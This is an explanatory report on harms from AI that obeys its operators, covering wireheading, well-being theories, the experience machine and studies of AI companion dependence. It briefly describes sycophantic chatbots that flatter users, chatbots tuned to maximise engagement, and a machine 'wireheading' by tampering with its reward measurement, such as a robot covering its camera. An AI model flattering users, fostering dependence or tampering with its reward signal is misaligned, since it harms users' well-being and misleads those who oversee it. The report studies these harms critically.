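# Social harms from advanced AI that stays under human control

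## What is meant by social harm from AI that stays under control

Social harms from controlled AI are ways people's lives get worse while AI systems do what their operators tell them. These harms can occur without AI slipping out of human control or people turning it into a weapon, which are the dangers most writing on AI risk covers.

Suppose a man lives alone and works from home. His AI assistant answers his mail, orders his food, picks films he likes for the evening and writes the birthday message to his brother. It keeps him company when he is low, and when he tells it to stop suggesting that he go out, it stops. After two years he has left his choir, rarely sees his brother and no longer trusts himself to write a difficult letter. The assistant has made no mistakes, he could have cancelled it at any time, and he considers it the best thing he pays for.

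### Control and its neighbours

An AI system is under control if it follows the instructions of its operator, the person, company or state that deploys it, and the operator can correct it or switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, uses "control" for only one of three abilities that humans need when they hand a task to an AI. The first two are understanding what the AI will do and telling it what they want. Control is the ability to regain command of the situation when understanding and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it.

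"Alignment" is a looser word. In the narrow sense, an aligned system tries to do what its operators intend. In a wider sense, it serves human values, or what people would value after careful thought. The narrow sense is the relevant one here, because a system aligned in the wide sense would probably not have let the man's life shrink as it did. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how a system can pass its safety checks and still be "compliant without being constructive".

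An AI system's operator is often not its user. For example, a company may run a chatbot that a lonely person talks to. If the company earns more the longer he talks, a chatbot that keeps him talking all evening is following its instructions well.

Social harms differ from three better-known dangers: loss of control, in which the AI acts against its operators; deliberate misuse, in which an operator wants to hurt someone, say with a bioweapon or a fraud; and state oppression, in which a government uses obedient AI to watch and coerce its citizens. Social harms can happen without anyone wanting the damage, though a company may well tolerate it. Existing catalogues make similar distinctions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 categories. Overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, rising inequality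 and the devaluation of human effort each have their own category, separate from malicious use and from AI that pursues its own goals. The catalogue does not rate likelihood or severity, so it is evidence only that people worry about these harms. AISafety.info, an introductory website mainly about loss of control, also lists economic upheaval and destabilizing social change among the other consequences of powerful AI.

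Harm from a controlled system can be hard to distinguish from harm from a misaligned one. Sycophancy, for example, is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. If a company notices that flattery increases sales and keeps it, the system is under control. If nobody wanted the flattery and training produced it anyway, that is a small failure of alignment, but the user can't tell the two cases apart.

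An existential risk, as defined in *Existential Risk*, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes futures in which people survive but can never again achieve much. Most writers don't count the social harms as existential, because people who are lonely or idle are still alive and may change course. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. Critch and Krueger kept to extinction for the more practical reason that people can agree on what it is and that it matters. Still, the classification depends heavily on whether a harm is permanent. One of Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for a single person is a lifetime prison sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive, so a comfortable but stagnant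 future that nobody could escape might also qualify. Philosophers have not settled the boundary, and Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

### How obedient AI can do harm

The simplest way AI under human control can cause harm is by giving people things they ask for that are bad for them. A friend sometimes refuses such requests or changes the subject, but a product that refuses loses customers. Training can also encourage models to comply. In one common method, people rank a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those ranked highly. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that these rankings need not match any fuller idea of a good life. A rater may like an answer on a quick reading even if a year of similar answers would be bad for the user.

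The obvious remedy, an AI that overrules its users for their own good, is paternalistic, and Laukkonen and colleagues also want to avoid paternalism. They would let users choose the longer-term goals that the system should hold them to, much as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. This helps only the people who choose it, and the man with the assistant told it to stop suggesting that he go out.

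Other harms can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. Critch and Krueger give the example of carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic incentives and the combined emissions are dangerous. They were writing about AI developers whose separate products become unsafe in combination, but the same structure applies to social life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 1,000 residents. Each resident who turns to an AI for small talk and small favours gains 5 points of convenience but takes 0.01 points from every other resident, who now has one fewer person to run into. The others lose 9.99 points in total (999 × 0.01), but each loses too little to notice. Once everyone has switched, each resident has gained 5 points and lost 9.99.

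No resident can repair this alone. Someone who goes back gives up 5 points and recovers none of the 9.99, since the other 999 residents caused that loss. Better advice to individuals or a more obedient AI wouldn't help, but an agreement among the residents might. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of such an agreement. Countries signed this treaty against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, 14 years after the scientific discovery. However, scientists could measure the ozone layer, while a decline in contact between neighbours is harder to measure and even harder to attribute to one cause.

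AI can also remove the need for an activity that had side benefits. People work for money, but a job also gives them a reason to get up, some company, practice at a skill and social standing. Customers don't pay for these benefits, so whoever automates the job has no particular reason to replace them. People can sometimes replace them on their own. For example, when desk work took exercise out of many people's lives, some took up running, but others didn't.

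These arguments are so far speculative rather than based on empirical evidence. More capable AI would affect these harms differently. As AI becomes able to do more, more activities become unnecessary, so the loss of their side benefits should grow fairly directly with capability. Bad requests could become more or less of a problem, because a system that knows its user better can both tempt them more effectively and give them better advice.

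### Three theories of well-being

Whether the man's life has got worse at all depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for the person living the life, as distinct from what is good for others or morally admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the standard division of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

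Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known early modern defender, held that what matters about a pleasure is its intensity and duration. A thought experiment tests that idea. A soul waiting to be born may choose either a full human life of eighty years or the life of an oyster, which feels only very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.01, the human's total is 8,000, which the oyster passes after 800,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life, however long the oyster lived. Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, though critics have long objected that this gives up hedonism.

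Desire theory is the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. In its standard form, what a person wants has to actually happen, but the person need not feel anything about it. A mother who wants her son abroad to be safe is better off if he is safe, even if no news reaches her. If he is dead and forged letters keep her cheerful, she is worse off. The difficulty with the theory is deciding which wants count, because people want things on impulse that they would not want on reflection.

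On an objective-list theory, certain goods make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Friendship is usually on the list, so a contented hermit who neither has nor wants friends is still missing something. The psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed a list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The theory is again open to the charge of paternalism, because someone has to decide what goes on the list.

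Theories of well-being disagree about whether the man with the assistant is worse off. A hedonist would judge by how he has felt over the two years, and may find nothing wrong. A desire theorist would ask whether he still wanted the choir, and whether he would have wanted it if he had thought about it more clearly. If well-being consists of a list of goods that includes friendship and accomplishment, he is worse off, whatever he says about it. "Flourishing" means a life that goes well as a whole in health, relationships, purpose, character and enjoyment. This is closest to the list view, so a researcher who measures the effects of AI by flourishing already partly favors that view.

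### History of the idea

John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the more advanced countries would rise between four and eight times, and that the struggle for subsistence would be nearly over. He thought evolution had shaped people for that struggle and worried that without it they would lose their "traditional purpose". He feared a general "nervous breakdown" and thought he could already see it in wives whose husbands' wealth had taken away their tasks. He also distinguished absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the wish to stand above others, which grows as general living standards rise. As a stopgap, he proposed sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts, and he trusted that with some experience people would learn to use their leisure better than the rich of his day did.

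*Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity. Keynes's fear that mass leisure would bring on a breakdown remains largely untested, because that leisure never arrived.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt saw the same danger in factory automation. Keynes had attributed it to instinct and long habit, but Arendt thought that modern society had come to see nearly everything as labour, so that even presidents and kings regarded their office as a job. Automation would free people from toil, as they had long wished, when they no longer knew what they wanted the freedom for. The result would be "a society of laborers without labor". If she was right, the trouble lies in the culture, which can change in a generation or two, faster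 than instincts can.

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) reprinted a passage about who would command the machines, a question neither of them had asked. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only on turning the page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

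Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than people, and considered two cases. If the machines make the decisions, people drift into such dependence that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Later writers call a similar process gradual disempowerment. If humans keep control, a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, while a kind one would meet their physical needs, supply wholesome hobbies and "treat" the dissatisfied, and people might be happy in the way domestic animals are. The scenario with the kind elite is closest to the subject of this report, because the machines obey and the rulers mean well, but it relies on a strong assumption about how few people would hold power.

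Critch and Krueger called part of this worry "human enfeeblement", meaning that people grow physically or mentally weaker through the help or interference of AI. They considered it a serious risk to the value of human society, but mostly treated it as something that makes extinction more likely, because weakened people and institutions would manage dangerous technology badly. They wanted someone to track attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills so that any decline would be noticed. They also warned that most studies of the internet's effects on health had been observational rather than experimental, which makes causes hard to establish.

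In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sorts the risks of very powerful AI into five classes: AI acting on its own account, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. The last class covers what could still go wrong after the other problems are solved. Amodei asks whether most people could end up "addicted" to AI interactions, or "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say, so that their lives go well but lack freedom or pride of accomplishment. He also asks whether people will find purpose when AI does everything better.

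Amodei traces the first two dangers to ordinary business incentives and to deals that users nominally agree to, and he sees early hints of them in reports of AI psychosis, suicides and chatbot romances. He presents them as scenarios and makes no claim about how likely they are. Reports about people in distress today are also weak evidence of what most people would do with far more capable systems. Amodei is fairly hopeful about purpose. He argues that people do not need to be the best at something to care about it, and that society has to break the link between earning money and self-worth. This is a fair answer to concerns about pride, but a weaker one for someone who has stopped seeing other people.

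The losses that could follow fall under five headings, and one life could suffer several of them:

- Wireheading: people produce pleasure or satisfaction directly, cut off from the activities that normally bring it.
- Anomie: shared norms no longer guide or limit what people want.
- Loss of social status: people lose the esteem and deference that others give them, relative to what those others give elsewhere.
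- Moral deskilling: people lose the ability to notice, judge and act on moral considerations, because they no longer practise it.
- Uneven flourishing: a wide gap opens between people whose lives go much better because of AI and people whose lives stagnate or get worse.

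## Wireheading: pleasure in place of a life

Wireheading, in the strict sense, means getting pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, for example through an implanted electrode, without the meal, win or friend that would normally cause it. In the wide sense, it also includes getting pleasure from drugs, simulated worlds, and media that a seller has tailored so closely to one person's tastes that they satisfy him without requiring anything of him. Obedient AI is more likely to spread the wide kind, because it requires only a product that people like, whereas the strict kind requires surgery.

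AI researchers also use the word "wireheading" for machines. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as an agent manipulating the apparatus that measures its reward, instead of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its own camera so that it sees no dirt. Wireheading in this sense is a fault in the machine, whereas a human can wirehead with the help of an AI that works perfectly.

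Human wireheading overlaps with addiction but isn't the same. An addict craves something and can't stop despite the damage, whether or not he still enjoys it, while a wirehead might enjoy every minute and be able to stop at any time. Ordinary entertainment differs from wireheading only in degree. A pastime is closer to wireheading the less it requires of someone and the more it replaces the rest of his life. A film, for example, gives pleasure through a story the viewer has to follow, and afterwards he goes home and talks about it.

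### Rats and patients

The idea of wireheading comes from an accidental discovery in a rat laboratory. The psychologist James Olds was sending brief pulses of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that rats kept stepping on a pedal that delivered the current. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Hungry rats often ignored food to keep pressing, and Olds called the stimulated brain sites "pleasure centers".

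There have been few human cases. The best known is a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath called B-19. He had a history of suicidal depression and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part in Heath's brain-stimulation experiment. The experiment is now notorious because Heath also wanted to find out whether stimulation could make a gay man heterosexual. Heath gave B-19 a button to stimulate himself. According to Heath's record, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever the staff took the unit away. Heath wrote that the patient reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, but never quoted him saying the stimulation felt good.

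*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes what is probably the closest case on record to a human wirehead. Doctors had treated a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. She does not seem to have been happy. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected both washing and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive.

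These people were very ill, and their electrodes were crude. Their cases show that direct stimulation can dominate a person's life, but they are weak evidence of what a refined device would do to a healthy person.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has an explanation for how someone could press a button all day without being happy. He distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on different brain circuits. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he explains that the circuit for liking is small and fragile, while the one for wanting is large and robust and relies on dopamine. He suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

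Researchers judge what rats enjoy by watching their faces, which react one way to sugar and another to bitterness. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated one of the classic self-stimulation sites and found that the rats ate at least four times as much as normal. Yet their faces showed no extra enjoyment of sugar, and if anything more disgust. Rats that had lost about 99% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant pathways still reacted to sweetness as usual. Researchers did double the signs of liking, but only by injecting opioids into a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre.

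Some evidence also comes from humans. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The volunteers got less pleasure from erotic pictures, and activity in their brains' reward regions fell when the pictures appeared but not while the volunteers were waiting for them.

Some of the early electrode patients fit this account. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's report on two of them, concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. *Physical Control of the Mind*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy whose favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and was often impatient and anxious. More recently, doctors treated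 depression with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Their patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, but one suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years.

Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, by neuroscientists who study these circuits, suggests that the famous brain electrodes may have produced craving rather than pleasure. That isn't settled for every electrode, since some clearly relieve pain or distress. A future device might also reach the hotspots that generate pleasure.

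Whether a wirehead's life is going well is a hard philosophical question if he enjoys the state. If he only craves it, even someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters would call it a bad life. Products that produce craving are probably also more likely to appear than products that produce enjoyment, because the brain's wanting system is a larger target and a company that counts how often its customers come back is measuring wanting.

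### The experience machine

Suppose somebody solved the technical problem and the pleasure was real. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes in his brain and has any experiences he likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the choice is for life and the person forgets having made it. Friendly, trustworthy aliens run the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others.

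Nozick's target was hedonism. The argument goes:

1. If hedonism is true, a person of average happiness would be better off in the machine, because it would feel better.
2. Even when they set aside their duties to others, nearly all reasonable people would rather stay in reality.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. If it matters in this way to so many people, the best explanation is that contact with reality really is good for a person in itself.
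5. So hedonism is false.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Most people care about money, for example, but that doesn't show that a hermit who doesn't is making a mistake. Still, philosophers treated the machine as decisive for decades. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) reports two empirical objections. One is that the large majority who choose reality disappears when distractions are removed from the scenario. The other is that people may be choosing reality because it is familiar, which psychologists call status quo bias.

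In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine a stranger at the door, who explains that their whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those who heard nothing about their real life wanted to return to it. The figure was 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared only about living in reality, we would not expect so many to turn down the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is virtual.

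His groups had about 24 students each, so the 13% is three people. The reversal also introduces a bias, because life in the machine is now the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. 54.5% of the students said the machine would be best for Boris himself, while 16% of those who read Nozick's original version chose to plug in.

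Weijers later broke down the gap of roughly 40 percentage points in his slides for Weijers (2019), *There's No Place Like Home*. About 12 points came from neutralising the status quo, another 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 16 from removing other distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works. So familiarity explains some of the resistance to Nozick's machine, though perhaps less than the title of the earlier paper implies. Weijers thinks answers to a fair version of the question give no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

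Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that Boris's machine life is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who values reality but gives pleasure more weight could still tell him to plug in. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and surveyed 81 people online, of whom 73 chose reality. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland answers that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 would have picked that option. The harder problem for Rowland is that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even a person who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, in case reality matters too. The choice is therefore weak evidence of how much pleasure someone would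 give up for reality.

Basil Smith offered a different reply to De Brigard, arguing that there may be no bias to explain, because leaving the machine means losing one's friends and home, and it is reasonable to want to keep them. Weijers tested part of this on American online workers. When the machine offered a better life among simulated people, 42% of 140 participants said that accepting would be best for them. A second group of 101 read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be permanently out of reach, and 68% of this group accepted. Weijers infers that people matter more than reality does. But losing every real friend also makes real life much worse, so the second group may have preferred simulated people to having no family or friends.

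Together, the surveys suggest that most people place some value on reality but would give it up for enough pleasure or company. However, respondents were answering questions about science-fiction scenarios and did not have to act on their answers. Status quo bias, if it is real, would make people refuse a machine offered all at once, but it would do little to prevent a gradual change, and it would keep them there once they were inside.

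### From obedient AI to mass wireheading

The proposed route to mass wireheading relies on gradual change, starting with AI making personalised stimulation cheap. A film studio has to please millions of people with one film, whereas an AI system can make a film for one viewer and change it while he watches. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, write that people, especially the young, already use AI widely for entertainment. This part of the route seems well supported, although people may not find the cheap content satisfying. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines online discussions of "AI slop", the usual insult for mass-produced AI content. Some posters liked it, and one said of a video of AI-generated cats, "This is the AI slop that I want." Others saw it as a sign of cultural decline and missed the older internet. Better systems may win over people who object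 to the quality, but some people would probably still object to the content because AI made it.

The seller needs a number to improve, and the obvious candidates are approval and time spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that viewers watch one version of an evening's entertainment for 90 minutes and rate it 8 out of 10, while they watch another for 150 minutes and rate it 6. A system that optimises for approval picks the shorter version, and one that optimises for time picks the longer. In Berridge's terms, ratings come closer to liking and time comes closer to wanting. Neither measures whether the viewer had meant to do something else that evening, such as phone his sister. Kommers and Holtzman would rather judge AI content by what it adds to meaning, identity and social connection, which they call "thick entertainment". That sounds like a better target, but no company could easily measure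 it every day.

The effect of competition between sellers depends on how customers pay. Competition is supposed to remove any restraint, because a company that encourages its users to stop for the night loses them to one that doesn't. Kommers and Holtzman predict that entertainment will become a primary business model for the large AI companies, which have enormous investments in infrastructure to recover. If so, the competitive pressure will be strong. Advertising brings in more money with every extra hour of use. With a flat monthly fee, though, a customer who watches for five hours a day brings in the same money as one who watches for one, and costs more to serve. Parents might also pay extra for a product that stops. So competition could produce products that limit use as well as products that maximize it, though probably not for the customers who most need the limits.

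The last step, withdrawal from everything else, has the weakest evidence. A man who is awake for 16 hours and spends ten of them on work and chores has six left. If entertainment grows from three hours to five, the time for everything else shrinks from three to one. But if AI takes over the work and chores, he has 16 hours to fill and could watch for five and still sing in a choir, though it is unclear whether he would. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, cites a survey of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps in which the heavier users socialised less with real people, though loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Withdrawal can also reinforce itself, because each singer who stays at home makes the choir a little less worth attending.

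One objection to this scenario is that people don't want to end up wireheaded. In a 2021 experiment at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3% of participants called it a good future that people should try to bring about. This is good evidence that people would vote against such a future. It is weaker evidence that they wouldn't reach it through a series of small purchases, because each purchase only requires the customer to prefer something like an evening's programme to going out, not to approve of the final state.

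Another objection is that people would develop a tolerance. The more someone eats of one food, the less pleasant it tastes, but other foods stay as pleasant as before. Variety can therefore keep pleasure from fading, and AI can supply endless variety. Drugs may be worse, because on Berridge's account of addiction, repeated use can make people want a drug more even as they like it less. So some people might get bored and stop, while others become trapped in a habit they no longer enjoy. Tolerance is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that there will be a society of happy wireheads than to doubt that there will be a society of unhappy ones.

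The most hopeful objection is that a capable assistant serving its user's long-term interests would advise him against this. It could point out that he had stopped seeing his brother. People pay personal trainers to make them do things they would rather not do, so there may be a market for such an assistant. But a user can tell an obedient assistant to stop, as the man in the earlier example did. The assistant would also need some view of what its user's long-term interests are, and if its designers were hedonists and the machine was good enough, it might recommend plugging in.

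Of these, only the strict kind of wireheading might require AI much more capable than today's. Advanced AI could speed up the neuroscience behind implants and drugs. If Berridge is right about how robust the wanting system is, devices that produce craving may well arrive before devices that produce bliss.

### What the theories imply, and three hard cases

A hedonist has to approve of a wirehead who truly enjoys it, at least if no other life would feel better. Mill tried to avoid conclusions like this by ranking some pleasures above others in kind. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* explains why neuroscience may make that ranking harder to defend. If all pleasures come from the same circuit, "bolted on" to different experiences, then the pleasure of an opera and the pleasure of an electrode have much in common. The research so far tends to support a shared circuit. The Berridge Lab's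 *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* also describes pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to a sensation.

On desire theory, whether wireheading is good for someone depends on what they want. A machine could give someone who only wants certain feelings everything he wants, but it can't satisfy a father's desire to raise his children well by making him feel as if he had. An objective-list theorist would say that the wirehead has pleasure but lacks friendship, knowledge and accomplishment. A further question is whether it would be an existential catastrophe if a whole society were in such a state and could never leave it.

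The theories are harder to apply to lives that only partly resemble the wirehead's. A nurse might have a painless implant that lifts her mood, but still work, argue with her teenage son and play football on Thursdays. This is wireheading in the strict sense, since the implant's current raises her mood directly, but it doesn't replace anything. All three theories could approve, provided that she wants the implant. Many people also seem to find such cases more acceptable. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill that makes experiences more pleasant. The share in favour was 29% for the machine and 53% for the pill, which leaves the user in the real world with real people.

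A remaining worry is whether the nurse's feelings still respond to what happens to her. If she is as cheerful at her mother's funeral as at a wedding, she has lost something that an objective list might include, and she may stop noticing when her marriage is in trouble. An implant that raised her baseline mood but left the ups and downs alone would be much easier to defend. Stimulation can even lead people back to their old activities, as the case of the depressed patient who wanted to go bowling again shows.

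Four friends might spend most of their waking hours in a world they know is simulated. They build a city there, argue about the drains and comfort one of the group through a divorce. Unlike Nozick's machine, this world does not deceive its users or surround them with puppets. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to users of virtual environments such as Second Life who find meaning in what they do there. The friendships are real on any theory, and so is much of the accomplishment, because designing a city is difficult even if nobody can live in it.

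A hedonist would ask only how the friends feel. A desire theorist would also ask what else they want. If one of them longs to see the actual Alps, the simulated ones won't satisfy that desire. On an objective-list theory, their lives could score quite well, though they would lack health and contact with nature. Their neighbours and ageing parents may have a moral complaint about what the friends owe to others, but that is separate from whether the friends' own lives are going well. The friends also depend on whoever runs the servers, and if the operator doubles the price, they can't move their city to another one.

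The last case is a retired bus driver of 71 who plays computer games for six hours a day and says he is content. He worked for 45 years, and it seems rude to call him a wirehead for doing what he likes. He is not obviously addicted either, since he has no trouble stopping for lunch. *Video Game Addiction and Emotional States* links craving in people with gaming disorder to more activity in a brain region associated with desire and less in one that probably helps restrain cravings. If he began playing more and enjoying it less, that would be a warning sign, and it would concern a hedonist as much as anyone else.

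How the games work also matters. Chess against a stranger of his own strength is a challenge, and winning is a small accomplishment. Suppose an AI secretly adjusts every opponent so that he narrowly wins seven games out of ten, because that ratio keeps him playing longest. He feels the same as before, so a hedonist would see no loss. A desire theorist would say that he wanted to beat someone and has not done so. On an objective-list view, his accomplishment is now mostly fake, and this version of his retirement is close to wireheading.

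## Dependence on AI companions and chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The companies behind Replika and Character.AI built their chatbots largely for this purpose, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way.

Companions are the closest thing on sale today to wireheading in the wide sense. A lonely man who wants to feel heard normally has to ring a friend, who may be busy or want to talk about her own problems. A companion gives him that feeling at any hour and requires nothing in return. But unlike someone stimulated by an electrode, he still has to put his troubles into words and think about the replies, and he may get good advice. Companions can also lead users back to other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which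 some of the users interviewed had practised difficult conversations with a companion before having them with, for example, a supervisor.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley's view that conversations with chatbots lack the sense of being known by another person. On the desire theory of wellbeing, people who want somebody to know them, as most do, are worse off in that respect with a chatbot than with a friend.

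### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and becoming distressed without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The study separately measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life.

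Hours of use are a poor guide to dependence. A programmer may work with a chatbot all day and not care if his employer replaces it with another, while a woman who writes to a companion for only ten minutes a day, whenever she feels anxious, may be unable to cope without it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may reveal dependence better than session length.

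Attachment can also be harmless. A widower might enjoy chatting to a companion before bed and be sad if the company shut it down, but still see his daughter and friends. People get attached to pets and radio presenters too. The attachment becomes a problem if he can't manage without the companion, or if he gives up things he cares about to spend time with it.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had probably crossed that line. During more than a year of isolation and stress, this user exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. When an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected despite knowing it was software, grieved for it and stopped using it. The operator was entitled to change its product, so the AI was under control throughout. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes another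 user who felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This suggests that isolation can come before dependence, which complicates nearly all the research on dependence.

### How common it is

Using AI for company is already common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants, and only 5% used a dedicated companion. The French research institute Crédoc found that 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as a psychological support, friend or romantic partner. These users had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. American teenagers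 use companions more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters had tried one and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

Dependence on AI seems to be much rarer than using it for company. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to it. The report also estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If the same share applied to all of them, about a million people would be affected. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI has an interest in a low figure and dependent users may never write anything that reveals their dependence. But far more than a million people use AI for company, so most of them are probably not seriously dependent.

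### Experiments

A single conversation with an AI companion can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with different manners. A useless chatbot had no effect, and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's journal, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the benefit also appeared when people talked to it daily for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the human conversation partner was a stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved students' well-being.

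In a two-week study, however, only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a short journal entry every day. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. A simpler explanation is that the pairs had met briefly beforehand and might run into each other again on campus.

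The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their 12,365 French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI generally found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone.

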